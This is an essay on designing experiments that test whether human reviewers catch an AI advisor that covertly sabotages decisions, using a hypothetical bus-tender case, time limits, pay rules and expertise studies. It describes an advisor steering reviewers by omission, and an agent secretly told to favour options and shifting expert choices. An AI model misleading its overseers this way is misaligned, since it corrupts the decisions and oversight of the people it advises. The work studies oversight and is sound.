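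There is little direct evidence on how much the number of conversation turns matters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), language-model judges followed debates between two AI debaters and were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Unlike the bus advisor, though, a debater has an opponent who can point out misleading claims. The experiments also tested a lone AI consultant arguing for a single answer. In one-turn exchanges, judges tended to be more accurate when the consultant was stronger, but the trend could be due to chance, and it did not appear in longer exchanges. This weakly suggests that longer conversations favour a skilled advisor, but the result may not hold for human reviewers.

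### Minutes per page

How tight a 30-minute limit is depends on how much the reviewers have to read. If the sixty-page tender file has 400 words a page, reading all of it at 240 words a minute takes about 100 minutes. The students therefore have to skim or search, and they would still have to if the limit were 40 minutes.

For the same reason, a designer cannot reuse a time limit from another experiment. Knowing that participants got ten seconds for a tissue image or sixty for an alien doesn't tell us how long a reviewer needs for a tender file. The designer can, however, reuse the method for choosing the limit. Rastogi and colleagues first ran a short version of their study to find times that ranged from barely enough to plenty. Rosbach and colleagues calculated that participants needed at least about seven seconds to enter an estimate, found in a pilot that this was too short, and settled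 on ten, the average time of the fastest pilot participant.

For the bus experiment, a pilot with no time limit would show how long people from the same pool take. Suppose a quarter of them finish within 15 minutes, half within 25 and three quarters within 45. A 15-minute limit would then cut short roughly three quarters of reviewers, a 25-minute limit half and a 45-minute limit a quarter. Describing limits by the share of reviewers they cut short also makes experiments with different materials easier to compare. The pilot should include both the honest and the sabotaging advisor, because a persuasive case for South may lead people to stop early.

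Minutes per page is still a crude measure. Adding forty pages of standard legal terms to the back of the file would roughly halve the time per page, but a reviewer who used the table of contents to skip them would lose almost no time. An experiment about time should change the limit and keep the file the same.

### Several limits and an untimed arm

Testing three or more time limits will show how the sabotage rate changes with time, but the designer then has to decide whether each reviewer works under one limit or all of them. Using the same people throughout needs fewer participants but carries a risk, which the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues illustrates. Its 159 participants worked in four five-minute blocks, with clocks present in every other block. Over-reliance on recommendations that came first was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could be chance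 (p = 0.13).

The comparison was weak partly because the effects of time pressure continued after the clocks were removed. People who started without clocks behaved differently in their later block without them, because they had been through a timed block in between and kept up much of its pace. Swaroop and colleagues therefore gave each person only one condition in their second experiment, which found the much larger difference. Rastogi and colleagues gave every participant all four limits in random order. Randomising the order spreads any carry-over evenly across the limits, but the carry-over can still make their effects look more alike than they are. Giving each reviewer only one limit is therefore safer for a decision-sabotage experiment.

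Each limit also needs its own honest baseline, because hurried people make more mistakes with any advisor or with none. The average score of people who solved the alien puzzles without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51 when the clocks were on. If ten-minute bus students chose South 55% of the time with the sabotaging advisor and 30% with the honest one, excess sabotage would be 25 points. Subtracting the honest group's thirty-minute rate of 18% instead would give 37 points, which would wrongly count mistakes caused by haste as sabotage.

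Testing three time limits and an untimed arm, each with two advisors, takes eight groups, or 800 students at 100 per group. A designer who can run only four groups should probably keep the untimed arm and the limit that matches the workplace being studied, since adding a time limit between them mainly helps show the shape of the curve.

The untimed arm is worth its cost even if another arm has a very long limit, since people may hurry simply because they know a limit exists, as happened with the Raven's matrices. The untimed arm also shows whether the other limits constrained reviewers.

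Reviewers with no time limit need an incentive to keep working. *QuALITY* (2021), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages, gave some readers unlimited time and offered them a bonus of 50 cents per question for accuracy. They answered about 93% of the questions correctly. Other readers had only 45 seconds with the passage, and most of them chose a wrong answer on about half of the questions, which the dataset labels "hard". Readers judged that 81% of the hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context, compared with 74% of the easier ones.

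Designers of sabotage experiments could screen their decisions in the same way before involving any model. A decision that people get right in five minutes, or still get wrong after two hours, cannot show much about the effect of review time. Some decisions will pass the screening by luck, so the screening results will exaggerate the effect, and the real experiment needs new reviewers.

Later experiments used hard questions of this kind to test whether people can find the truth with help from unreliable advisors. In Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, people who had not read the full passage saw one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate. The same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard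 Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and people again did about equally well with and without arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), however, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after talking to a single advisor who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases.

Debate had a better result in Michael and colleagues' study, where judges could question the debaters over several rounds and decide when they had heard enough. The extra time may have helped, but so may the back-and-forth itself. The comparisons were also different. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with having no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared it with having one unreliable advisor. Both conclusions can be true, because two opposing advisors may be better than one unreliable advisor but no better than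 having no advisor. An experiment would have to vary only the time to show how much it contributed.

### Arguments over short limits

Short time limits appeal partly because they are cheap, but a better reason to use them is that real reviewers are often in a hurry. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, produce material faster than people can meaningfully review it. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying attention to what they approve. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists a similar failure, in which human oversight becomes overloaded before anyone can step in. A test that gives reviewers several hours for each decision would not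 represent these conditions.

A short time limit might also let researchers study how well reviewers would oversee more capable models that don't exist yet. A reviewer with ten minutes to check advice from today's model may be about as outmatched as one with a whole day to check advice from a much stronger model.

The problem with this second argument is that lack of time creates only one kind of disadvantage. A hurried student misses the guarantee clause because they never reach page 41. A stronger model might rely on a battery-wear formula that the student reads carefully and sees nothing wrong with. More time would fix only the first failure. Researchers couldn't tell the two apart in an experiment with a ten-minute limit, and a clumsy saboteur would score well even if its flaw were obvious to anyone who reached the right page.

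Withholding information from reviewers may be a better substitute for a capability gap than limiting their time. The judges in the debate experiments could not read the whole passage, so they stayed at a disadvantage however long they thought. Experimenters could similarly withhold the price list from the bus students, who would then have to ask the advisor what a battery costs. This also imitates a stronger model imperfectly, but it does not depend on rushing people.

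Short limits can also help compare two models. If unhurried reviewers catch nearly every flaw, both models will score close to their honest baselines, and the experiment cannot distinguish them. A tighter limit can widen the gap between their scores, but the resulting ranking applies only to hurried reviewers.

A high sabotage rate under a short time limit is good evidence of risk in workplaces that give reviewers about that much time, but only weak evidence that the model is skilled at deception. Results from reviewers who had no time limit are better evidence of skill, provided those reviewers had a reason to keep checking.

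### Taking the limit from a real workplace

A short time limit, such as ten minutes, can be justified as realistic only if somebody has found out how long reviewers take in practice.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used AI agents to write software. The developers rarely watched the agents work and did most of their checking on the finished code. They checked more carefully when more was at stake. One read every line of code in serious projects that formed part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Some took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done or taking passed tests as proof that the code was correct. When an agent fixed one mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again in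 case it had changed something else.

Interviews like these show which conditions an experiment should copy, though not how many minutes reviewers should get. The clock should start when the finished advice arrives. Reviewers should know how serious the decision is and have the same shortcuts as the staff, such as a summary of the checks the advisor claims to have made. A saboteur in a real office could fake that summary, so leaving it out would make the test too easy for the reviewers.

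The time limit can come from the office's own records. A procurement department could log the length of each AI-written recommendation and the times when a member of staff opened and signed it. These logs will overstate the checking time, because documents stay open through phone calls and lunch. Observing a few reviewers directly, with their agreement, would show by how much.

The designers should then reproduce the spread of review times and not just the average. Suppose that a flaw takes 20 minutes to find on average, and that half of an office's reviews last 6 minutes and half last 60. Reviewers miss 74% of the flaws in the short reviews and 5% in the long ones, so the office misses about 40% overall. An experiment that gave everyone the average of 33 minutes would find a miss rate of 19%, less than half the office's actual rate. The long reviews cannot make up for the short ones because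 most of their extra minutes come after the reviewer has found the flaw.

Giving reviewers a realistic quota would produce some of this spread without having to assign it. It would also let approval fatigue build up if the sabotaged tender comes after a run of ordinary ones, whereas reviewers given a single tender at the start of a session are at their freshest.

Time limits taken from a workplace also go out of date. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed heavy users in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked for the same company. Those developers often split work into small pieces, partly to make the results easier to check. Agents have become much more capable since then, and a reviewer who now receives a week's worth of work at once may spend far less time on each page than they did in 2025.

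## Choosing what reviewers are paid for

Reviewers use extra time only if they have a reason to, and the flat fee in the bus experiment gives students none. A designer who wants to know what motivated people would catch has to pay reviewers differently. But payment rules reward different things, and some can lower the sabotage rate without making anyone check the advice more carefully.

### What each rule rewards

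Designers who use flat pay can still encourage checking through the instructions. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check AI-written sentences for factual errors and paid most of them by the hour. The researchers explained why the work mattered and told participants to spend more time on fewer sentences.

Paying reviewers per completed task rewards them for rushing. If a student earns €5 per tender and needs six minutes to accept the advice or thirty to check it, accepting pays €50 an hour and checking pays €10. This pay rule is appropriate only in an experiment about offices that reward staff for the number of files they close.

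A bonus for each correct decision rewards checking, provided it is large enough. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derived the condition. Let *p* be the chance, in the reviewer's eyes, that the advice is right, and *r* the chance of being right after working the problem out alone. A right decision earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working it out takes effort worth λ. A reviewer who cares only about the money accepts the advice without checking if

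p ≥ r − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a student thinks the advisor is right 90% of the time, expects to be right 98% of the time after checking, and would want €4 for the effort. With a €10 bonus and no penalty, checking raises the chance of winning by eight percentage points, which is worth only €0.80 on average, so the student signs without checking. Checking becomes worthwhile only when the bonus exceeds €50. Real students are less driven by money than this, but the example shows why a bonus that looks generous can have little effect on people who trust the advisor.

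The formula depends only on the sum of the reward and the penalty, so a €25 bonus with a €25 fine should work as well as a €50 bonus alone. But the fine has to apply to every wrong decision. If reviewers are fined for accepting bad advice but not for rejecting good advice, they can avoid fines by rejecting everything.

Designers can also give the decision real consequences, for example by sending €20 to a charity for every tender a student gets right. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) used real consequences in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, where 572 participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that if they won, the researchers would carry out their decision. Participants gave an average of £25.80 after talking to an AI, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences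 could be due to chance.

The experiment can't show whether real money protects people from being steered, because everyone faced the same stakes. The decision also had no right answer, and neither kind of advisor had a hidden aim. When they suggested an amount, both kinds suggested about £36 on average.

### Paying people to disagree

One way to try to reduce over-reliance is to pay reviewers for not following the advice. Holstein and colleagues tested a version of this with 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, participants saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and either accepted the suggestion or classified the image themselves. One group earned 6p for every right answer. A second earned 3p for a right answer and another 3p if they had worked it out themselves. A third earned 3p for a right answer and another 6p if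 they had worked it out themselves and the AI's confidence was low. Participants in each group could earn at most £1.80.

| Share of suggestions accepted | No bonus for working alone | Bonus on every image | Bonus on low-confidence images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Images where the AI was better than people | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Images where people were better than the AI | 22% | 15% | 13% |

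Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but mostly where people should have relied on it. The bonus on every image cut acceptance by 44 points where the AI was better and by only 7 points where people were better.

Some of the participants' apparent independence from the AI was also fake. People in the group with a bonus on every image often chose to classify an image themselves and then entered the AI's answer. The rate was 45%, against 17% in the group without such a bonus. Some will have honestly agreed with the AI, but several participants wrote that they did it for the extra pay.

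Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 64.3% without the bonus, 63.2% with the bonus on every image and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but differences of about a tenth of a standard deviation could easily arise by chance in groups of 60. The fall in reliance was more than ten times as large by the same measure, too large to be due to chance.

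The formula explains the blanket distrust. A bonus θ for a right answer reached alone changes the condition for accepting the advice to

p ≥ r + (θr − λ)/(γ + β)

For the student above, who gets €10 for a right decision, a θ of about €4.08 just compensates for the effort, so the student checks whenever checking would help. With a θ of €10, the right-hand side is 1.56. A probability can't exceed 1, so the student would refuse even a perfect advisor's advice.

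In a decision-sabotage experiment, this kind of distrust looks like vigilance. Suppose students in the bus experiment earned €10 for every bad recommendation they overruled, and 40% of them responded by rejecting whatever the advisor recommended. Because there are only two bids, those students would all choose correctly in the sabotage group, where the advisor recommends South, and incorrectly in the honest group, where it recommends North. If everyone else behaved as before, the sabotage rate would fall from 46% to 28% and the honest baseline would rise from 18% to 51%. Excess sabotage would be minus 23 points, although nobody had read the tender file any more carefully. An experimenter without an honest group would see only the fall in the sabotage rate.

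Targeting the bonus at low-confidence advice would not solve the problem here. A saboteur could switch the bonus off by sounding certain.

### Money helps where effort helps

Studies that paid people for correct answers, rather than just for working, have had mixed results on whether the money improves decisions. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) offered the largest payments. It tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on problems that people tend to get wrong in predictable ways. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, and others could earn about $130, more than the median student's monthly income.

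The students offered $130 spent 39% longer on each question, but most of them made the same mistakes. In one problem, students had to work out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer, which depends partly on how rare the disease is. When the problem was stated in percentages, only about one answer in ten was close to correct, whatever the bonus. The larger bonus also did not change anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull estimates towards it.

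Performance clearly improved with the larger bonus on only one test, the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to 48%. The test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. A student who doubts the first answer can disprove it by simple addition, whereas doubting an answer about mammograms does not show the student how to calculate the right one.

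The detection curve leads to the same distinction. In the earlier example, if a bonus made reviewers check for 14 minutes instead of 10, they would miss 39% of model A's flaws instead of 51%. They would still miss 40% of model B's flaws, because they never recognise the ones that remain.

Mazes are a favourable case for paying reviewers for correct answers, because anyone who traces the path will find out whether an exit is real. In Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 114 people chose which of four exits led out of a large maze, with suggestions from an AI that was usually right. Each person earned a bonus of one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents.

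Vasconcelos and colleagues also drew the AI's proposed path on the maze for half the participants. A wrong path ran through a wall, so it was much easier to catch. The researchers estimated that drawing the path reduced over-reliance more than twice as much as multiplying the bonus by fifty. A saboteur has no reason to make its errors this visible, but the comparison suggests that making the tender file easier to search may change the sabotage rate more than doubling the pay.

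The maze result may overstate how much a bonus affects people who see only one rate of pay. The researchers gave everyone both rates because people judge a sum against what they expect. A student who has heard only of a €10 bonus has no one-cent payment to compare it with.

Shaw and Nave (2026) found one of the largest improvements in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, again using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Their 450 participants could consult an AI that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. About half the participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they were right. When these participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed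 right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become distrustful of the AI.

Participants received the pay and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The Nairobi results suggest that much of the improvement came from the feedback. A bonus of a month's income raised scores on similar puzzles by 10 points, while 20 cents, a lottery ticket and feedback raised them by 22 points on a puzzle that participants attempted without AI. The populations and the exact puzzles differed, so this is weak evidence. Feedback of this kind would ruin most sabotage experiments anyway, because telling reviewers that the advisor's first recommendation was bad would prompt the suspicion that the experiment was meant to measure.

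### When better-paid people still follow the advice

Motivated people may work harder and still reach the conclusion the advisor suggests. Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right. The analysis covers 280 sentences on which the AI was least sure of its verdict and was right only about 60% of the time. People who worked without the AI were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

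The average hides a rise in accuracy, from 61.4% to 67.1%, on the sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong. The rise is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). These participants never saw the verdict, so the improvement did not come from resisting it. The AI mostly failed on sentences that people also found hard, and the bonus seems to have improved people's accuracy on hard sentences.

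Other participants saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. They did worse than people without the AI on sentences where the verdict was wrong, and the gap was, if anything, wider among those who could earn the bonus. This result matters most for a sabotage experiment, because every reviewer in the sabotage group faces wrong advice. Participants who saw only the AI's search results and quotations, without its conclusions, showed no over-reliance on the AI, with or without the bonus.

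Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, came closer to the conditions of a sabotage group because their AI was nearly always wrong, though not on purpose. They asked participants about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and let them decline to answer. In three of their five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the results of the 843-person experiment in which every question came with a reminder of the stakes.

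| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI available, no stakes | AI available, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |

The stakes did not help people who had no AI, presumably because people cannot remember a turtle just by trying harder. They did help people who could consult the AI, who asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Even so, the stakes restored only about a third of the accuracy that people had lost by having access to the AI. People with both the AI and the stakes answered about three quarters of the questions wrongly and lost an average of six cents per question, although they could have declined to answer for free. The results were similar in another experiment, where people were shown the advice without asking for it.

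### Size and time

The size of the bonus explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. Ten cents changed behaviour in the film quiz, while $130 did almost nothing for the mammogram problem. The size of the bonus seems to matter relative to the effort it has to pay for. Ten cents can be enough to get someone to leave a button unpressed, which takes no effort, but reading sixty pages takes an afternoon and would probably need a much larger bonus.

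Within a single task, the size of the bonus matters. Enke and colleagues found that students' response times were almost the same with no bonus as with a possible bonus of $1.30. Only the $130 bonus made them work longer. A designer who compared only the two smaller amounts would have concluded that money could not motivate these students. Comparisons with the no-bonus condition are slightly weaker than the comparison between the two bonuses, because every student answered the unpaid questions first.

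A time limit can also cancel the effect of a bonus. In the image task, a participant who spent longer on one image had less of the five minutes left for the others, so the bonus could mainly shift effort from some images to others. The group with the targeted bonus got through 23.6 images on average, compared with 25.4 in the group with no bonus for working alone. Lack of time can't explain the Nairobi results, because students had up to 100 minutes and none of them used it all. It also doesn't explain the weak effect in the fact-checking study, where the bonus did slow people down.

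Designers who want to test how pay affects reviewers should do so in the untimed arm, or under a limit that few reviewers reach, because a binding deadline stops reviewers however much is at stake.

### Choosing a rule

What reviewers should be paid for depends on the conclusion the experiment is meant to support. To find out whether a model can fool careful experts, designers should pay for correct decisions, and pay enough that reviewers wouldn't check for longer if offered more. To represent a workplace, they should copy its incentives, even if these are poor. Salaried procurement officers get no bonus for choosing North, but they may have to defend the choice to a manager. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who were accountable for accuracy relied less on automated aids. Telling reviewers that they will have to explain their decision to an experienced buyer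 costs almost nothing and may be more realistic than cash.

When comparing two models, using the same payment rule for both matters more than which rule is used. Reviewers in the honest group also need the same rule, with the same wording, or the honest baseline will come from reviewers working under different conditions.

Reviewers should be paid only for correct decisions. Paying for disagreement, time spent or reported suspicion lets them earn money without finding the flaw. Paying for reaching a threshold, such as 80% correct, favours reviewers who judge fewer sentences. Someone who gets 68% of sentences right has a 38% chance of reaching that threshold on six sentences but only an 18% chance on twenty.

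A pilot can then settle the amount. The designers might offer some students nothing extra, some €10 and some €50, test each amount with both an honest and a sabotaging advisor, and record how long the students spend in the file. If €50 produces no more checking than €10, €10 is enough. If checking time is still rising at €50, the main experiment's results will apply only to moderately motivated students, and the write-up should make that clear.

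Large bonuses are expensive. If students chose as they did in the original example, a €50 bonus would cost €6,800 for the two groups of 100. Paying €500 for a correct choice to one student in ten, drawn at random, gives the same expected reward and costs about the same on average. A lottery therefore saves money only if people respond more strongly to a small chance of a large prize than to the €50 bonus. Enke and colleagues could afford a bonus of a month's income because they ran the experiment in Nairobi. Running it there suits a question about human reasoning in general, but not one about the staff of a European city.

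Reviewers also have to notice the bonus and believe it is real. Enke and colleagues showed students the amount just before the paid questions and later asked them to recall it. About two thirds recalled it exactly. They also chose a laboratory that forbids deceiving participants. Researchers running a sabotage experiment can't promise no deception, because they mislead participants about the advisor, but they can promise that everything they say about payment is true. Some participants will doubt even a sincere promise. Maier and colleagues told everyone that their study involved no deception, and only 64% of the people who had been talking to a human believed it.

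Designers should announce the payment rule only after people have signed up. Holstein and colleagues review research on crowdsourcing contests, which found that payment schemes change who takes part, so a bonus in the advertisement could attract sharper or more competitive reviewers. Designers then couldn't tell how the money affected any one person's checking. For the same reason, they must randomly assign pay levels after recruitment.

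The rule may also be unfair to students in the sabotage group, who are more likely to lose the bonus because the experimenters set out to mislead them. Paying everyone the full bonus after the experiment has been explained to them would fix this without affecting the results, as long as nobody hears about it in advance.

### When pay makes no difference

If the designers randomly give half of the sabotage group a bonus and find the same sabotage rate in both halves, how to interpret the result depends mostly on the checking time.

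| Checking time with the bonus | Sabotage rate with the bonus | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The bonus was too small, reviewers did not notice it, a deadline stopped them, or they were already trying hard |
| Longer | Unchanged | More of the same checking does not reveal this flaw, or the advisor talked reviewers out of their doubts |
| Unchanged | Lower | Reviewers became more distrustful or more focused, and the honest baseline will help to show which |
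| Longer | Lower | Reviewers on flat pay had stopped too early |

Only the second row supports the claim that better-motivated people would be fooled as often, and only for bonuses of about that size and flaws of about that kind. The first row leaves the question open. Telling the second row's two explanations apart requires reading the conversations to see whether reviewers ever reached the page with the flaw.

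A difference that is not statistically significant may still be far from zero. In the fact-checking study, the standard error implies that the bonus could have changed unaided accuracy by about −3 to +8 percentage points. An eight-point improvement would matter a great deal in a sabotage experiment. Enke and colleagues had a larger sample and could rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points on their most abstract problems, but they could not rule out gains of 14 to 18 points on the more intuitive versions.

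Pay can also lower the sabotage rate without changing excess sabotage. If a bonus reduced the sabotage rate from 46% to 36% and the honest baseline from 18% to 8%, excess sabotage would stay at 28 points. The students would compare bids better, but the advisor would add as many bad decisions as before.

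## Choosing who reviews

Paying students can get them to read page 41 of the tender file, but it can't teach them that a battery may wear out before the bus does, which a procurement officer probably already knows. Officers are much harder to recruit than students, so designers need to know what they would gain from using experts. The gain depends on which subjects the experts know well.

### Four kinds of expertise

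Subject knowledge helps a reviewer recognise flaws. In the detection curve, it mostly raises the ceiling P, the share of flaws a reviewer can find at all.

Practice at the task helps a reviewer find the flaw sooner. A buyer who has compared a hundred bids may go straight to the guarantee terms, which lowers κ, the average time to find the flaw. A battery engineer who has never read a tender knows the technology but lacks this practice.

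Experience with AI advice can make a reviewer check more or less, depending on how good the past advice was.

Fewer people are trained to expect deception. Auditors and fraud investigators learn to ask what a document leaves out and who gains from the omission. People who use AI every day have seen it make many mistakes, but few have knowingly dealt with an advisor that was working against them.

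Most studies of experts compare people with more and fewer years in a job, which mixes the effects of knowledge and practice. Much of the evidence comes from medicine.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Every mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

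| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), an announcement from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. They got about five and a half of the 12 misleading cases right, compared with about two and a half for the inexperienced group. Experience clearly helped, but only a lot of it made much difference, and the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong.

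Correct suggestions hid nearly all the difference in accuracy between the three groups, so designers can't pick out the best reviewers by watching how they do with an honest advisor.

Because the study had no condition in which the radiologists worked without suggestions, it can't show how much of the 59.9-point difference came from correct suggestions helping inexperienced readers and how much from wrong ones misleading them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. A sabotage group faces bad advice every time, so the high error rate is less of a problem for designers of sabotage experiments than for hospitals.

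In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. On those scans, inexperienced readers gave an all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers gave 19 both times. The groups had performed about equally well without the AI, so experience seems to have helped readers resist the bad advice. But 30 readings per group from a few people are weak evidence, and the very experienced group's unchanged count may be partly luck.

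Both of these studies tested advice that asserted something false, whereas the bus advisor misleads by omission. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had failed to flag fell from 71% to 39%. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), covering what appears to be the same study, reports that the radiologists were good at rejecting the AI's false alarms but much worse at noticing what it missed.

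The most skilled readers may even lose the most when an assistant fails to mention something, because they would have found more on their own. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. An experiment that tests experts only on false claims could therefore make them look safer than they are. To cover both cases, designers need some tenders where the advisor misstates a fact and others where it omits one.

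### Physicians with training in AI

In a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), knowing about AI did not protect physicians from bad advice. *Trust or Verify?* is the trial's protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

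Physicians who got the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who got the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 20. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages seem to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the physicians' reasoning scores fell by an average of about 23 points on the flawed cases, twice the overall difference. A designer who mixes sabotaged and honest advice needs to report results for each separately, because a combined average would understate the effect of the sabotage.

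The trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had it. Untrained physicians might have scored 73% as well, or 50%. Two other studies give some reason to doubt that knowledge of AI helps much. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. If the difficulty lies in taking advice generally, learning how language models work doesn't address it. Requarth also describes a study in which people used ChatGPT on law-school admission questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about how well they had done, but judged it less accurately.

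Lack of time probably doesn't explain the errors of the physicians in Pakistan. They had 75 minutes for six cases, an average of twelve and a half minutes each, and probably could have checked more than they did. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a similar trial in which 50 American physicians had an hour for up to six cases. The Americans spent an average of 519 seconds per case with a language model and 565 seconds without, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. At that pace six cases take 52 to 57 minutes, so few of them would have run out of time in 75 minutes, provided the cases in the two trials were about equally long.

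Experts can fail to benefit from good advice as well as fail to reject bad advice. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the language model scored 92% alone, but physicians who could use it scored 76%, about the same as physicians without it. In a sabotage experiment, reviewers like these would make more wrong decisions in the honest baseline than the advisor's quality would suggest.

### Lay people, medical students and doctors

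Lay people may be much easier to mislead than physicians. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on images of skin conditions. Some participants also read a language model's explanation of the AI's diagnosis. The explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong.

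Some of the difference between the groups may come from their tasks, however. Lay people only had to say whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had to list the diseases that could explain an image (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

Medical students provide a cleaner comparison, because the researchers gave them the same task as the physicians. The students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more often. They had studied medicine but had seen far fewer patients, so practice seems to protect people in a way that knowledge alone does not. This is a reason to be wary of using business students as stand-ins for buyers in the bus experiment, even if they have taken a course on procurement.

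The order of events may explain why family doctors resisted bad advice about skin disease while radiologists with 15 years' experience accepted bad advice about mammograms. Xu and colleagues found that physicians became more deferential when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. This fits the earlier guess that hurried people keep whatever answer is already in front of them, and suggests that the order can matter even without a tight deadline. Designers who compare experts with novices should therefore give both groups the advice at the same point in the task.

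### Deferring without making a mistake

Specialists can be easy to steer when there is no error to catch. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026) with 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics used to work out what caused what. The analysts evaluated a fictional advice programme for farms and recommended either expanding or ending it. Fifty of them used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and 11 chose to work without an agent. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, describes the study in detail.

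As they worked, the analysts made four decisions about method, such as how to measure a farm's productivity. For each decision, the researchers picked two reasonable options and told the agent to favour one, chosen at random. The agent had to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it. The analysts did not know that the agent had been given a preference.

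The analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. Because the agent's preference was random, analysts who ignored it would have matched it about half the time, so the agent shifted roughly 36 decisions in every 100. Although 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, only 15% mentioned that their arguments had come from it.

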